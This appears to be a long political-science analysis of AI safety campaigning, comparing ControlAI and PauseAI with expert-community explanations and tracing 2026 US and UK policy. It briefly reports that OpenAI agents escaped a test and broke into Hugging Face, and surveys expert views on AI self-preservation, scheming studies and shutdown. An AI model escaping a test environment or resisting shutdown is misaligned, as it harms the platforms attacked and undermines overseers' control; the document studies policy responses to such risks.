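ControlAI arguably had a harder subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge had public opinion and much of the press on its side. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. This is a good reason to judge ControlAI's results generously. But a new subject can also be an advantage, because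 few backbenchers have taken a public position that they would need to reverse.

Other parts of the comparison are less useful. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge was for local councillors and Greenpeace's was for voters. Results UK, a charity that campaigns against poverty, took 40 years to build up its membership of parliamentary groups. The Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group began among Conservatives who already had connections in the party.

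The authors also had a stake in the result. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and could comment on a draft before publication. The authors disclosed all this and invited criticism, but they chose the comparison campaigns, judged how demanding each request was, and recommended more funding for ControlAI. They rated the difficulty of ControlAI's request as "high", although the British statement largely asks the government to keep a promise.

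The most serious problem is that the study measures signatures, which donors can't use to judge how likely a campaign is to succeed. Friends of the Earth got its climate bill into the government's legislative programme 18 months after launch, and Parliament passed it two years later. The People's Pledge contributed to a referendum that took Britain out of the EU. After 21 months, ControlAI had a backbencher's bill that the government opposed. It may still succeed, and 21 months is not long for a new subject.

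### PauseAI and the volunteer model

The study also left out PauseAI, which would probably have been the closest comparison. PauseAI works on the same subject, in the same Parliament and during the same years, but relies mainly on volunteers and protest. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in 2023, and supporters then set up national groups in other countries, including Britain and the United States.

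A protest is easier to copy than a parliamentary briefing. Volunteers need a date, a place, placards and a demand, most of which they can take from a website or a news report. ControlAI's briefings require paid staff who know how a legislature works and can answer its members' questions. PauseAI can therefore spread further through the media, though its groups still need personal contact between organisers and new members to last. But its local volunteers may have little access to the officials who could meet their demands.

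PauseAI's British group has tried to combine the two models, and by August 2025 it had collected 60 politicians' signatures for its letter to Google DeepMind. Asking a company to keep its word is easier than asking ministers to regulate, so that number doesn't prove that volunteers are more persuasive. ControlAI has moved in the other direction, with local Citizens Chapters and an online tool for writing to legislators. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten of the 125 signatures, or at most one for every 1,000 emails. The emails may also have made some lawmakers more willing to accept a briefing.

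### Why parallel campaigns are not a boomerang

In the boomerang pattern, foreign allies press a government that has refused its own citizens. ControlAI's supporters mostly press their own governments. British MPs question British ministers, and Canadian senators sign a statement about what Canada should do. The British campaign has not asked the Canadian Parliament to help change British policy. The Canadian campaign began while the British one was still gaining supporters.

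The campaigns could become connected later. Miotti's post describes a coalition of countries that would ban superintelligence at home and then use inspections, sanctions and other tools to prevent its development elsewhere. Pressure from such a coalition on the United States would be leverage politics. It would also be a boomerang if American advocates had asked for it after failing in Washington. No country has yet passed the ban this plan requires.

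"Diffusion" may slightly overstate what has happened so far, because much of the spread consisted of one organisation hiring staff in another country. The method will have spread more fully if independent groups can use it and get similar results. lgonza and the co-author plan to study volunteers and other organisations that have tried the Direct Institutional Plan, to separate how well the method works from how skilled ControlAI's staff are.

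## The rival explanation: experts rather than advocates

Andy Burnham's silence about ControlAI is weak evidence that the group didn't influence him, because prime ministers rarely credit pressure groups. But if his concern about AI came from the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, Haas's theory of epistemic communities explains his conduct better than Keck and Sikkink's theory of campaigners.

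### The case for the experts

On this account, governments changed course because they did not understand a new technology and turned to people who did. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and officials had no familiar rule for dealing with a system that its developers could not fully explain. In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research had helped make such systems possible, said publicly that they were worried. The British government, which had played down existential risks that March, then recruited researchers and adopted their view that the most capable models might be dangerous in ways that only testing would reveal. It also staffed and funded a permanent institute based on that view.

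Haas describes the uncertainty that leads officials to consult experts by citing the political theorist Jon Elster, who argued that decision makers can usually list the possible outcomes of a choice but cannot say how probable each one is. The US senator Chuck Schumer apparently had this difficulty with AI. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that he went round the room at one of his AI forums asking guests for their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

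The expert account also explains why Britain moved so quickly without what an advocacy campaign usually needs. Nobody had to present victims, shame ministers or find a stronger ally, because the government had no policy on extreme risks that it badly wanted to keep.

But leaders may also consult experts to serve aims they already have, as Haas concedes. The British government wanted to lead the world on AI, so its conduct in 2023 fits that explanation too.

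### Which experts?

Members of an epistemic community must have recognised expertise and share principled beliefs, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy enterprise. Whether AI safety qualifies depends heavily on who counts as a member. AI researchers in general have the recognised expertise, but they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. The smaller group of AI safety specialists agree much more, but many of their colleagues doubt that the field has earned its authority.

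The specialists meet the first criterion fairly easily, since most of them believe that preventing a global catastrophe should be a priority. They also have a recognisable policy enterprise. Researchers at METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes test models for dangerous capabilities and advise companies and governments on the results, which is close to what Haas means by directing professional competence at a set of problems. They disagree about licences and a pause, but members of an epistemic community can disagree over particular policies. It is doubtful whether they meet the other two criteria, shared causal beliefs and shared tests of validity.

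### Do the experts agree on what would cause a catastrophe?

The best-known survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean was 50.5 per cent. People who attend an event on extinction are presumably more worried than most, which is a reason to be careful about any self-selected sample.

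Advocates sometimes present the 2023 survey results as evidence of agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It partly relies on the finding that 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. A 10 per cent chance of disaster would justify a great deal of precaution, but these respondents were a minority, and they may have shared the worry without agreeing on its causes.

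Researchers with similar credentials can give very different estimates of the risk from AI. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate of the probability of catastrophe at about 50 per cent and LeCun's at zero, while the treaty proposal quotes Bengio's as 20 per cent. These differences are hard to attribute to ignorance of how the technology works.

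Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the reasoning behind such numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. The table gives some of the results, with averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
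|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

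The first two percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that catastrophe deserves research and that the warnings are exaggerated, so the 77 per cent does not measure agreement with the warnings.

Field found two clusters of answers. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think people could simply switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives of its own. These are rival sets of causal beliefs, so AI researchers as a whole do not meet Haas's second criterion. The safety researchers might, because their averages are much closer to the ends of the scale.

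That second finding needs a larger sample. Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of respondents, about ten people at most, and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Every average for the group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews, suggests that even specialists are more divided than outsiders might think. The interviewer asked them to give their own views without deferring to others, which may have brought out disagreements they usually leave unspoken.

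Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. His table shows that 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (This conflicts with his abstract, which says that only 21 per cent had heard of it.) He concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Knowing the terms may also just be a sign of belonging to the group that invented them.

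Opinions may well have shifted since these surveys, because the most capable models and the most serious security incidents came later. If researchers now agree more than they did, the expert account fits 2026 better than 2023.

### Who checks the claims?

Peter Haas's criterion for validity is fairly lenient, because a group can use its own standards. Another political scientist, Ernst Haas, expected epistemic communities to believe in tests from outside the community as well.

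AI safety has many internal standards. Many researchers publish first on the forum LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that authors must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the second, and that working on alignment professionally is not sufficient. It also reports that some researchers outside universities told David Krueger they avoid traditional conferences because everyone they want to talk to is already working with them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow for research on the newest models. These are reasonable grounds for skipping peer review, but skipping it gives outsiders less reason to trust the results. The article does not come from a hostile outsider, since Transformer's main funder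 is Coefficient Giving.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. He classified the papers alone and was arguing for a new code of research practice, so this is only a pilot. Even so, by his calculation the true share of papers with independent verification is unlikely to exceed 28 per cent.

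The probability of extinction is much harder to check than the result of an experiment, which can at least be repeated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom), so each estimate depends on a person's own views about timelines, technical difficulty and government. If one specialist answers 10 per cent and another 90, they have no agreed way to find out who is closer. One response is to collect opinions more systematically. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts, in which participants usually revise their answers after seeing what others said. Another response is to survey language models, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 of them. Neither method provides an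 independent test, since experts can converge on a mistake and language models learn from what people have written.

Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, found that professional societies of space scientists and lawyers helped get space debris onto the agenda of a United Nations committee, which later adopted guidelines under the influence of experts from the space agencies. Scientists can settle many of their disagreements about debris by tracking and counting it, but they cannot count AI catastrophes that have not happened.

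AI safety fits a revised version of the theory better. According to Machoň, the political scientist Mai'a Cross judges an epistemic community mainly by its cohesion. She looks for a common culture, competitive selection and training, and frequent meetings in person. AI safety has all of these, including a training programme that Transformer describes as nearly as competitive as Harvard. But the same Transformer article argues that this closeness encourages groupthink, since researchers and funders often share offices, houses and friends. Cohesion may help a group persuade a minister without making its claims more reliable.

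Haas's own behavioural test is whether members would withdraw if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, and it is not yet known whether they would. Some researchers have at least criticised their own side's evidence. Transformer quotes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" by AI systems with the failed attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. The paper takes the risk seriously and calls for better experiments. Members of an epistemic community should behave this way, but accepting criticism of a method is much easier than giving up the belief that brought them into the field.

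### An early attempt to apply the theory

Well before ChatGPT, Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) used epistemic-community theory to explain why AI researchers had influenced companies and governments between 2013 and 2019. His examples included an open letter on autonomous weapons signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, and a group of 52 experts whose work the European Commission planned to use in its AI regulation.

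He used five conditions from Cross for when an epistemic community is likely to persuade:

1. The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
2. The experts have access to decision makers and understand them.
3. Good data exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts get involved early, or while officials are still treating the subject as technical.
5. The experts are more credible and more united than their rivals.

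Belfield judged that all five had favoured the AI community. He also claimed that its members had strong shared causal beliefs and tests of validity, but cited no survey to support this. His community included campaigners and staff of non-governmental organisations, whom Haas would have placed in a social movement. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen studied one of his main examples, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as an advocacy campaign, so it serves as an example for both theories.

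His explanation combined expertise with bargaining power, which skilled workers had because they were few and companies were competing for them. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June the company announced that it would not renew it. This case fits Haas badly because Google needed its engineers but did not lack knowledge about its own contract.

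Belfield expected the subject to become more political and thought that the "window of influence may be shrinking", though he did not expect it to close. Instead, experts gained much more influence in 2023, and researchers who had written guidelines for companies were soon advising a prime minister. Belfield had allowed for this by noting that jumps in capability could keep creating new policy problems. The subject also became more political, as he expected, which the Paris summit and the Trump administration later showed.

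He left open whether the community would stay united, and it did not. He had listed OpenAI, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute among the research groups that the AI community had founded. By the autumn of 2023 the Algorithmic Justice League was helping to hold a rival briefing in Washington, and AI Now was criticising the industry's influence at Bletchley. The employees' bargaining power also looks weaker. Transformer reports that companies have restricted what their researchers can publish. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

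### How the ideas pass from person to person

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, began to study AI safety with four colleagues. They published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in 2024. Their research started with the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy that the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried had set up before his company collapsed. Ahmed explains in an interview with Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they looked at whom the fund had supported and what those people had in common. Many had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books and blogs.

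The group then made a qualitative study of four places where the community produces and passes on its ideas, which the announcement of a talk at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists as:

- **Online community-building.** Web forums and career advice bring newcomers in and direct them towards particular jobs.
- **Forecasting.** Members put dates and probabilities on future AI, which gives others figures to quote.
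- **Safety research.** Authors share papers on the forums, often without peer review, and others quickly build on them.
- **Prize competitions.** Organisers offer money for work on questions they consider important.

Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that these practices reinforce each other and combine moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Members then take the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Some people help to spread the ideas without believing them. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used the fund's money to take a semester off teaching and saw it as just another grant. She also said that people on the forums had advised each other not to mention a project's links with effective altruism. If so, an official might mistake two reports from the same community for independent opinions.

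The paper calls AI safety an "epistemic community", but it does not test Haas's theory. It draws on the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's idea of an epistemic culture, meaning how a group produces knowledge and decides what to accept. A group can have a distinctive epistemic culture without recognised authority or any influence on governments. The paper therefore supports the claim that AI safety has its own standards of validity, but it does not show that ministers changed policy because they accepted the group's expertise.

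The study also has no comparison group. Researchers on bias and discrimination have their own funders, conferences and shared reading, and a similar study of them might find some of the same habits. Ahmed has worked at the AI Now Institute and is openly critical of AI safety, which makes the missing comparison more important, though it doesn't invalidate her observations.

### Three bodies that speak for the experts

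The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an official scientific assessment. Governments backed it at Bletchley, and Britain chose Bengio to lead it. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. Where experts disagreed, the writers described the different views. The first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The writers made no policy recommendations, which made the report easier for countries with different policies to accept but also let governments praise the science without acting on it. Weeks later in Paris, governments agreed on a statement that lacked the risk thresholds they had promised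 in Seoul.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. More than 100 people attended, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities. They agreed on research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They could agree mainly because they chose a subject on which rival companies and countries have some interest in cooperating. People can agree that better tests would be useful even if they disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The document gives funders and safety institutes a research agenda but does not bind any government.

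Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in England in October 2023. No government appointed the Dialogues. Participants at later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai also issued joint statements. People who disagree with a statement can decline to sign it, so the published texts contain little dissent. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed red lines that included AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. The campaigners who launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025 gave a very similar example, so the wording may have spread from scientists to campaigners. No government has turned these red lines into binding rules.

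The dialogues are probably the best evidence for a transnational epistemic community. Haas regards collaboration between people in different countries as a strong sign of such a community when they share no material interest, and Chinese and American scientists share few such interests at a time of rivalry over AI. However, the organisers invited people who were already concerned, so their agreement shows that the concern exists in both countries but does not show how common it is.

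Bengio helped lead all three projects, and he also signed the pause letter and the call for red lines. Governments that hear the same message from three bodies are therefore hearing partly from the same people. Three documents with overlapping authors are weaker evidence than three independent reviews would be, though Bengio may deserve the trust that so many organisers place in him.

### Where the theories disagree

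The two theories make different predictions on four points, although neither Haas nor Keck and Sikkink wrote them for AI:

| | Advocacy network | Epistemic community |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts contact? | Campaigners approach officials who have not asked | Officials seek advice, usually after a shock |
| What happens when experts disagree? | Campaigners cite the experts on their side and continue | The experts lose influence and politicians decide on other grounds |
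| How do members respond to contrary evidence? | They change the argument or frame but keep the cause | They withdraw from the policy debate |
| What survives a change of government? | Public promises, if somebody can make it costly to break them | Expert posts, procedures and ways of seeing the problem |

The evidence from Britain in 2023 is mixed, because contact went both ways. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience took its paper to Downing Street, and Matt Clifford went to an effective altruism conference to recruit staff. Belfield's remark that groups like his had petitioned for years without much success supports Haas's explanation, because it suggests that what changed was the government's demand for advice.

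The evidence on the second prediction is harder to reconcile with Haas. Experts disagreed openly in 2023, yet the safety researchers gained influence. A defender of his theory could reply that ministers made a political choice between two factions. That may well be true, but it means the ministers helped decide who counted as an expert as well as accepting what experts knew. The United States made a similar choice when it appointed Paul Christiano to lead safety work at its own institute. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts his estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe at about 50 per cent, ten times the median in the 2023 survey, though the two figures may not cover the same outcomes.

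The third prediction remains untested in Britain because no decisive evidence has appeared against the safety researchers' causal beliefs. The evidence on the fourth prediction is the most favourable to Haas. The institute outlived Sunak's government, dropped the word "safety" from its name, and in 2026 was still advising a prime minister from another party. The government postponed Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation, which had no staff or budget.

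The 2025 Paris summit is harder to explain with the expert account. Governments had no obvious reason to feel more certain about AI than in 2023, and they now had a report from about a hundred experts. If uncertainty and expertise were enough to give researchers influence, that influence should have grown. Instead, the hosts and the American delegation talked mainly about opportunity.

Haas never claimed that experts can overrule powerful states. One contributor to his special issue, G. John Ikenberry, found that economists planning the world economy after the Second World War could agree only in areas away from political conflict. By 2025 AI was central to a contest between the United States and China, and France had a national AI company to promote. Haas's theory can therefore fit the result, but only if it gives experts less influence over AI policy. The advocacy account has to be qualified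 in the same way, since campaigners had no leverage over Washington or Paris either.

The theories are slightly easier to tell apart by what lasted after the Paris summit. Bengio's panel continued and published a second edition in February 2026, as Haas would expect. Ministers abandoned their promise on thresholds with few consequences, which is a failure of accountability politics. But several companies published the safety frameworks they had promised for the summit, and Haas's theory does little to explain why a company keeps a public promise.

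### Authority from experts, pressure from advocates

Perhaps experts supply authority while advocates supply pressure. A minister is more likely to believe Bengio than a volunteer campaigner, but scientists seldom have the staff to follow a bill through two years of negotiation. The EU AI Act fits this view well. Researchers such as Markus Anderljung helped define which models needed stricter rules, while the Future of Life Institute fought the proposal to exempt foundation models from binding duties.

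A theory that combines experts and advocates can be made to fit any outcome, because its supporters can always say afterwards that a successful campaign had both and a failed campaign was missing one of them. To be useful, the theory should predict that governments act more often when both are present than when either is missing.

The campaign against autonomous weapons is already evidence against a strong version of the mixed view, in which expert authority and pressure from advocates are together enough to change policy. Thousands of researchers supported the campaign and experienced campaigners organised it, yet countries have agreed only to keep talking until 2028. At most, authority and pressure help when combined. The spread of AI safety institutes raises a different problem, because several governments copied Britain's institute, apparently without a domestic campaign demanding one.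 If further research confirms this, pressure is unnecessary for cheap, uncontroversial reforms, and the mixed view would apply only to costly measures such as binding rules.

The view also assumes that the roles of expert and advocate help each other, which may not be true when the same person plays both. An official might discount a scientist's technical advice after seeing his name on a petition. Researchers could test this by giving legislators identical briefings and telling only some of them that the author had signed a call for a ban. If those legislators trusted the briefing less, it would suggest that campaigning weakens the authority it depends on.

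Documents from Brussels would also test the mixed view. If they showed that negotiators had settled on both the computing threshold and binding duties before hearing from the researchers or the institute, that view would lose its best example.

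## Separating the network's effect from other causes

A network caused a change if, without the network, the change would not have happened, would have come later or would have taken another form. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the network, so they have to infer it. Documents from Brussels, for example, could show what negotiators had settled before they heard from advocates, but not what negotiators would have decided if no advocates had come.

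### How to show that a network mattered

One method is process tracing, which Wang Zijian used to study the EU AI Act. A researcher divides the claim that the network influenced a policy into steps and looks for evidence of each. The steps might be that a group wrote a text, an official read it and the government then adopted it. The claim fails if the steps happened in the wrong order, but the right order is only weak evidence for it, because many other people were probably writing to the same official. Evidence is stronger when it would be hard to explain without the network, like the twenty consecutive words that the British government's definition of frontier AI shared with a researchers' blog post.

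Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a group influenced a bill, then finds evidence that is four times as likely to exist if the group influenced the bill as if it did not. The chance rises to 80 per cent. A group's endorsement on the day a bill is launched is weaker evidence, because groups endorse many bills they had no part in writing. If an endorsement is only one and a half times as likely when the group had influence, it raises the chance from 50 per cent to 60.

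A second method, which Haas also recommended, is to compare countries. Amanda Murdie and three colleagues have done this for human rights, as they describe in a chapter of Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's *Transnational Advocacy Networks*. They linked public criticism of governments by more than a thousand international organisations to improvements in protection from abuses such as torture and killing. With that much data, researchers can allow for wealth, war and type of government. AI safety has had organised campaigns for only a few years and in few countries, so there is much less data to compare.

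The third method is to ask what would have happened without the network if everything else had stayed the same. This can easily become guesswork, but a researcher can check what the same officials were doing earlier, whether anyone else was offering the same proposal, and how governments reacted where there was no campaign.

At least three other causes could produce the same results:

- **Events and capability gains.** If these explain a policy, it should follow soon after an incident or a technical advance, deal with what went wrong, and also appear in countries without campaigns.
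- **Companies' interests.** If these explain it, the largest developers should find the rules easy to meet, or the rules should replace stricter ones.
- **States' own aims.** If these explain it, the policy should resemble what the government already wanted and come through channels it already used.

Philanthropic money is less of a rival explanation, because it pays for the network's briefings and drafts.

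### Ten weeks in 2026

All three causes were present in the second half of 2026, which makes it a hard case. The main events came within about ten weeks:

- **21 July.** OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later.
- **3 September.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). They introduced it on 23 and 24 September.
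- **About 8 September.** Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reported 153 million views of his post in 36 hours.
- **12 September.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The heads of OpenAI and xAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind soon agreed with him.
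- **23 September.** Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue briefed the UN Security Council.
- **By 26 September.** The United States and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI.
- **29 September.** President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

Other insiders besides Coxon spoke out. AI company employees wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and some endorsed the Sanders bill, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported.

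### The kill switch bill

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Critics quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) saw it as a hasty reaction to a single incident. The timing supports them, because the bill came two days after the incident, but its text looks too detailed to have been written that quickly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes detailed tests for which systems the bill covers, including more than $100 million in training costs and at least $500 million in revenue the previous year.

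The bill also might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, but this attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Legislators responding to the attack would presumably have written a bill that covered it. Most likely, Lieu and Moran already had much of the text and the attack gave them a reason to introduce it.

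The evidence that advocates wrote any of the bill is weaker. ControlAI and three other AI safety groups supported it when it came out, according to Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation*, so they probably knew about it beforehand. ControlAI had also worked on a British amendment with similar shutdown powers four months earlier. But Lieu had worried publicly about extinction from AI before ControlAI began lobbying legislators, and a shutdown power is a fairly obvious idea. Senator John Kennedy proposed a different version that would leave the switch with the companies. He tried to fast-track it on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

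Without the network, Congress would probably still have had a kill switch bill in 2026, perhaps with different details. Lieu's bill was in committee in late November, and he wanted the House to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Coxon's warning cannot have prompted the Sanders bill, because Sanders and Casar announced the bill five days before it. The Hugging Face attack could have, since OpenAI had disclosed it six weeks earlier. But the network had also been preparing. ControlAI had spent months sharing its own draft with congressional offices and advising on this bill.

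Sanders also had contact with a second organisation, the Future of Life Institute. A photograph in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows him speaking on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, one of the institute's projects. He had already announced the bill by then, so the speech shows a relationship but doesn't show where the idea came from.

The House bill's computing threshold may have come from Europe. The Standard reports that the bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, almost exactly the point at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The drafters could have taken the number from the Act, from advocates who knew it, or from the wider technical debate. Because it is a round number, the match is much weaker evidence of borrowing than a shared sentence would be.

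Sanders would probably have proposed some restriction on AI companies even without the network. He has long criticised large corporations, and he presented the bill as a way to stop "oligarchs" from building uncontrollable machines. But the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence is a more specific demand, which campaigners had been promoting for almost a year. That ban is the best American evidence of the network's influence in these months, although the bill has little chance of passing soon.

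### What Coxon's warning added

Congress reacted strongly to Coxon. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, the policy adviser Sam Silverman said it was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That claim is hard to reconcile with years of hearings and open letters, or with ControlAI's briefings for more than 90 congressional offices. Staff may have heard the briefings without passing them on, or politicians may have listened without seeing a need to act. Either way, Coxon's resignation seems to have drawn more attention in a few days than much of that work.

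But events didn't automatically draw attention. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed in July that she was surprised how far she had to scroll down the news to find the Hugging Face attack. The danger became a leading story only when someone with inside knowledge described it very bluntly.

Three days after Coxon's warning, as Miotti noted, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Burnham to back ControlAI's bill. ControlAI had the bill ready, and according to Ahmed, more than 125 British lawmakers already supported its milder demand, that the government recognise superintelligence as a security threat, by the end of July. Comparing the names of these supporters with those on the letter would help to separate the campaign's effect from that of the warning and the news coverage. The warning and coverage probably had more effect if most of the 70 were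 new supporters, whereas the campaign had prepared them if most had signed earlier.

Leicht argued in 2024 that, on many paths to very dangerous AI, smaller disasters would raise awareness anyway, so early advocacy might add little to it. The events of 2026 support his claim about awareness. They also suggest that advocates can influence how legislators respond to it, because a politician who wants to act within days will often choose from existing proposals.

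### The Security Council and the White House Accord

The network's part in the Security Council briefing is harder to identify. Common Dreams reports that France organised the session as the council's president, and that UN members had set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI through a 2024 agreement. AI would very likely have been on the agenda in September even without the red lines campaign. The attack made the subject urgent, and the speakers came from the companies involved.

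After the briefing, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, published his own demands in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). He wanted licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. The White House Accord, signed five days later, was much weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight.

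Companies' interests and the administration's aims explain the Accord better than advocacy does. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Companies could show concern without accepting licences or criminal liability. The administration had also acted on dangerous capabilities before the Hugging Face attack became public. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

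Advocates and safety researchers may still have influenced the Accord's contents indirectly. They had promoted outside testing for years, so the idea of an external auditor was already available to officials. But no available evidence connects this earlier work to the drafting, and officials could have taken the idea from the many other industries where auditors are standard.

The Accord has since gained deadlines. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Trump created the force on 4 October under Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.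 Campaigners can use these deadlines for accountability politics, even if they had no part in writing them.

Anthropic's behaviour shows why a company's concern about safety doesn't rule out self-interest. In October it circulated a draft bill that would let the federal government block dangerous models. Yeni Şafak reports that the bill would also override some state laws, and that an outside legal expert called it reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits and oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may believe that AI is dangerous and also prefer one federal law to many state ones. The company's response to a requirement that burdened it more than its rivals would be a better test of its motives.

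### The talks with China

The Chinese and US governments discussed AI during trade consultations before their leaders met (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China publicly called talks with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

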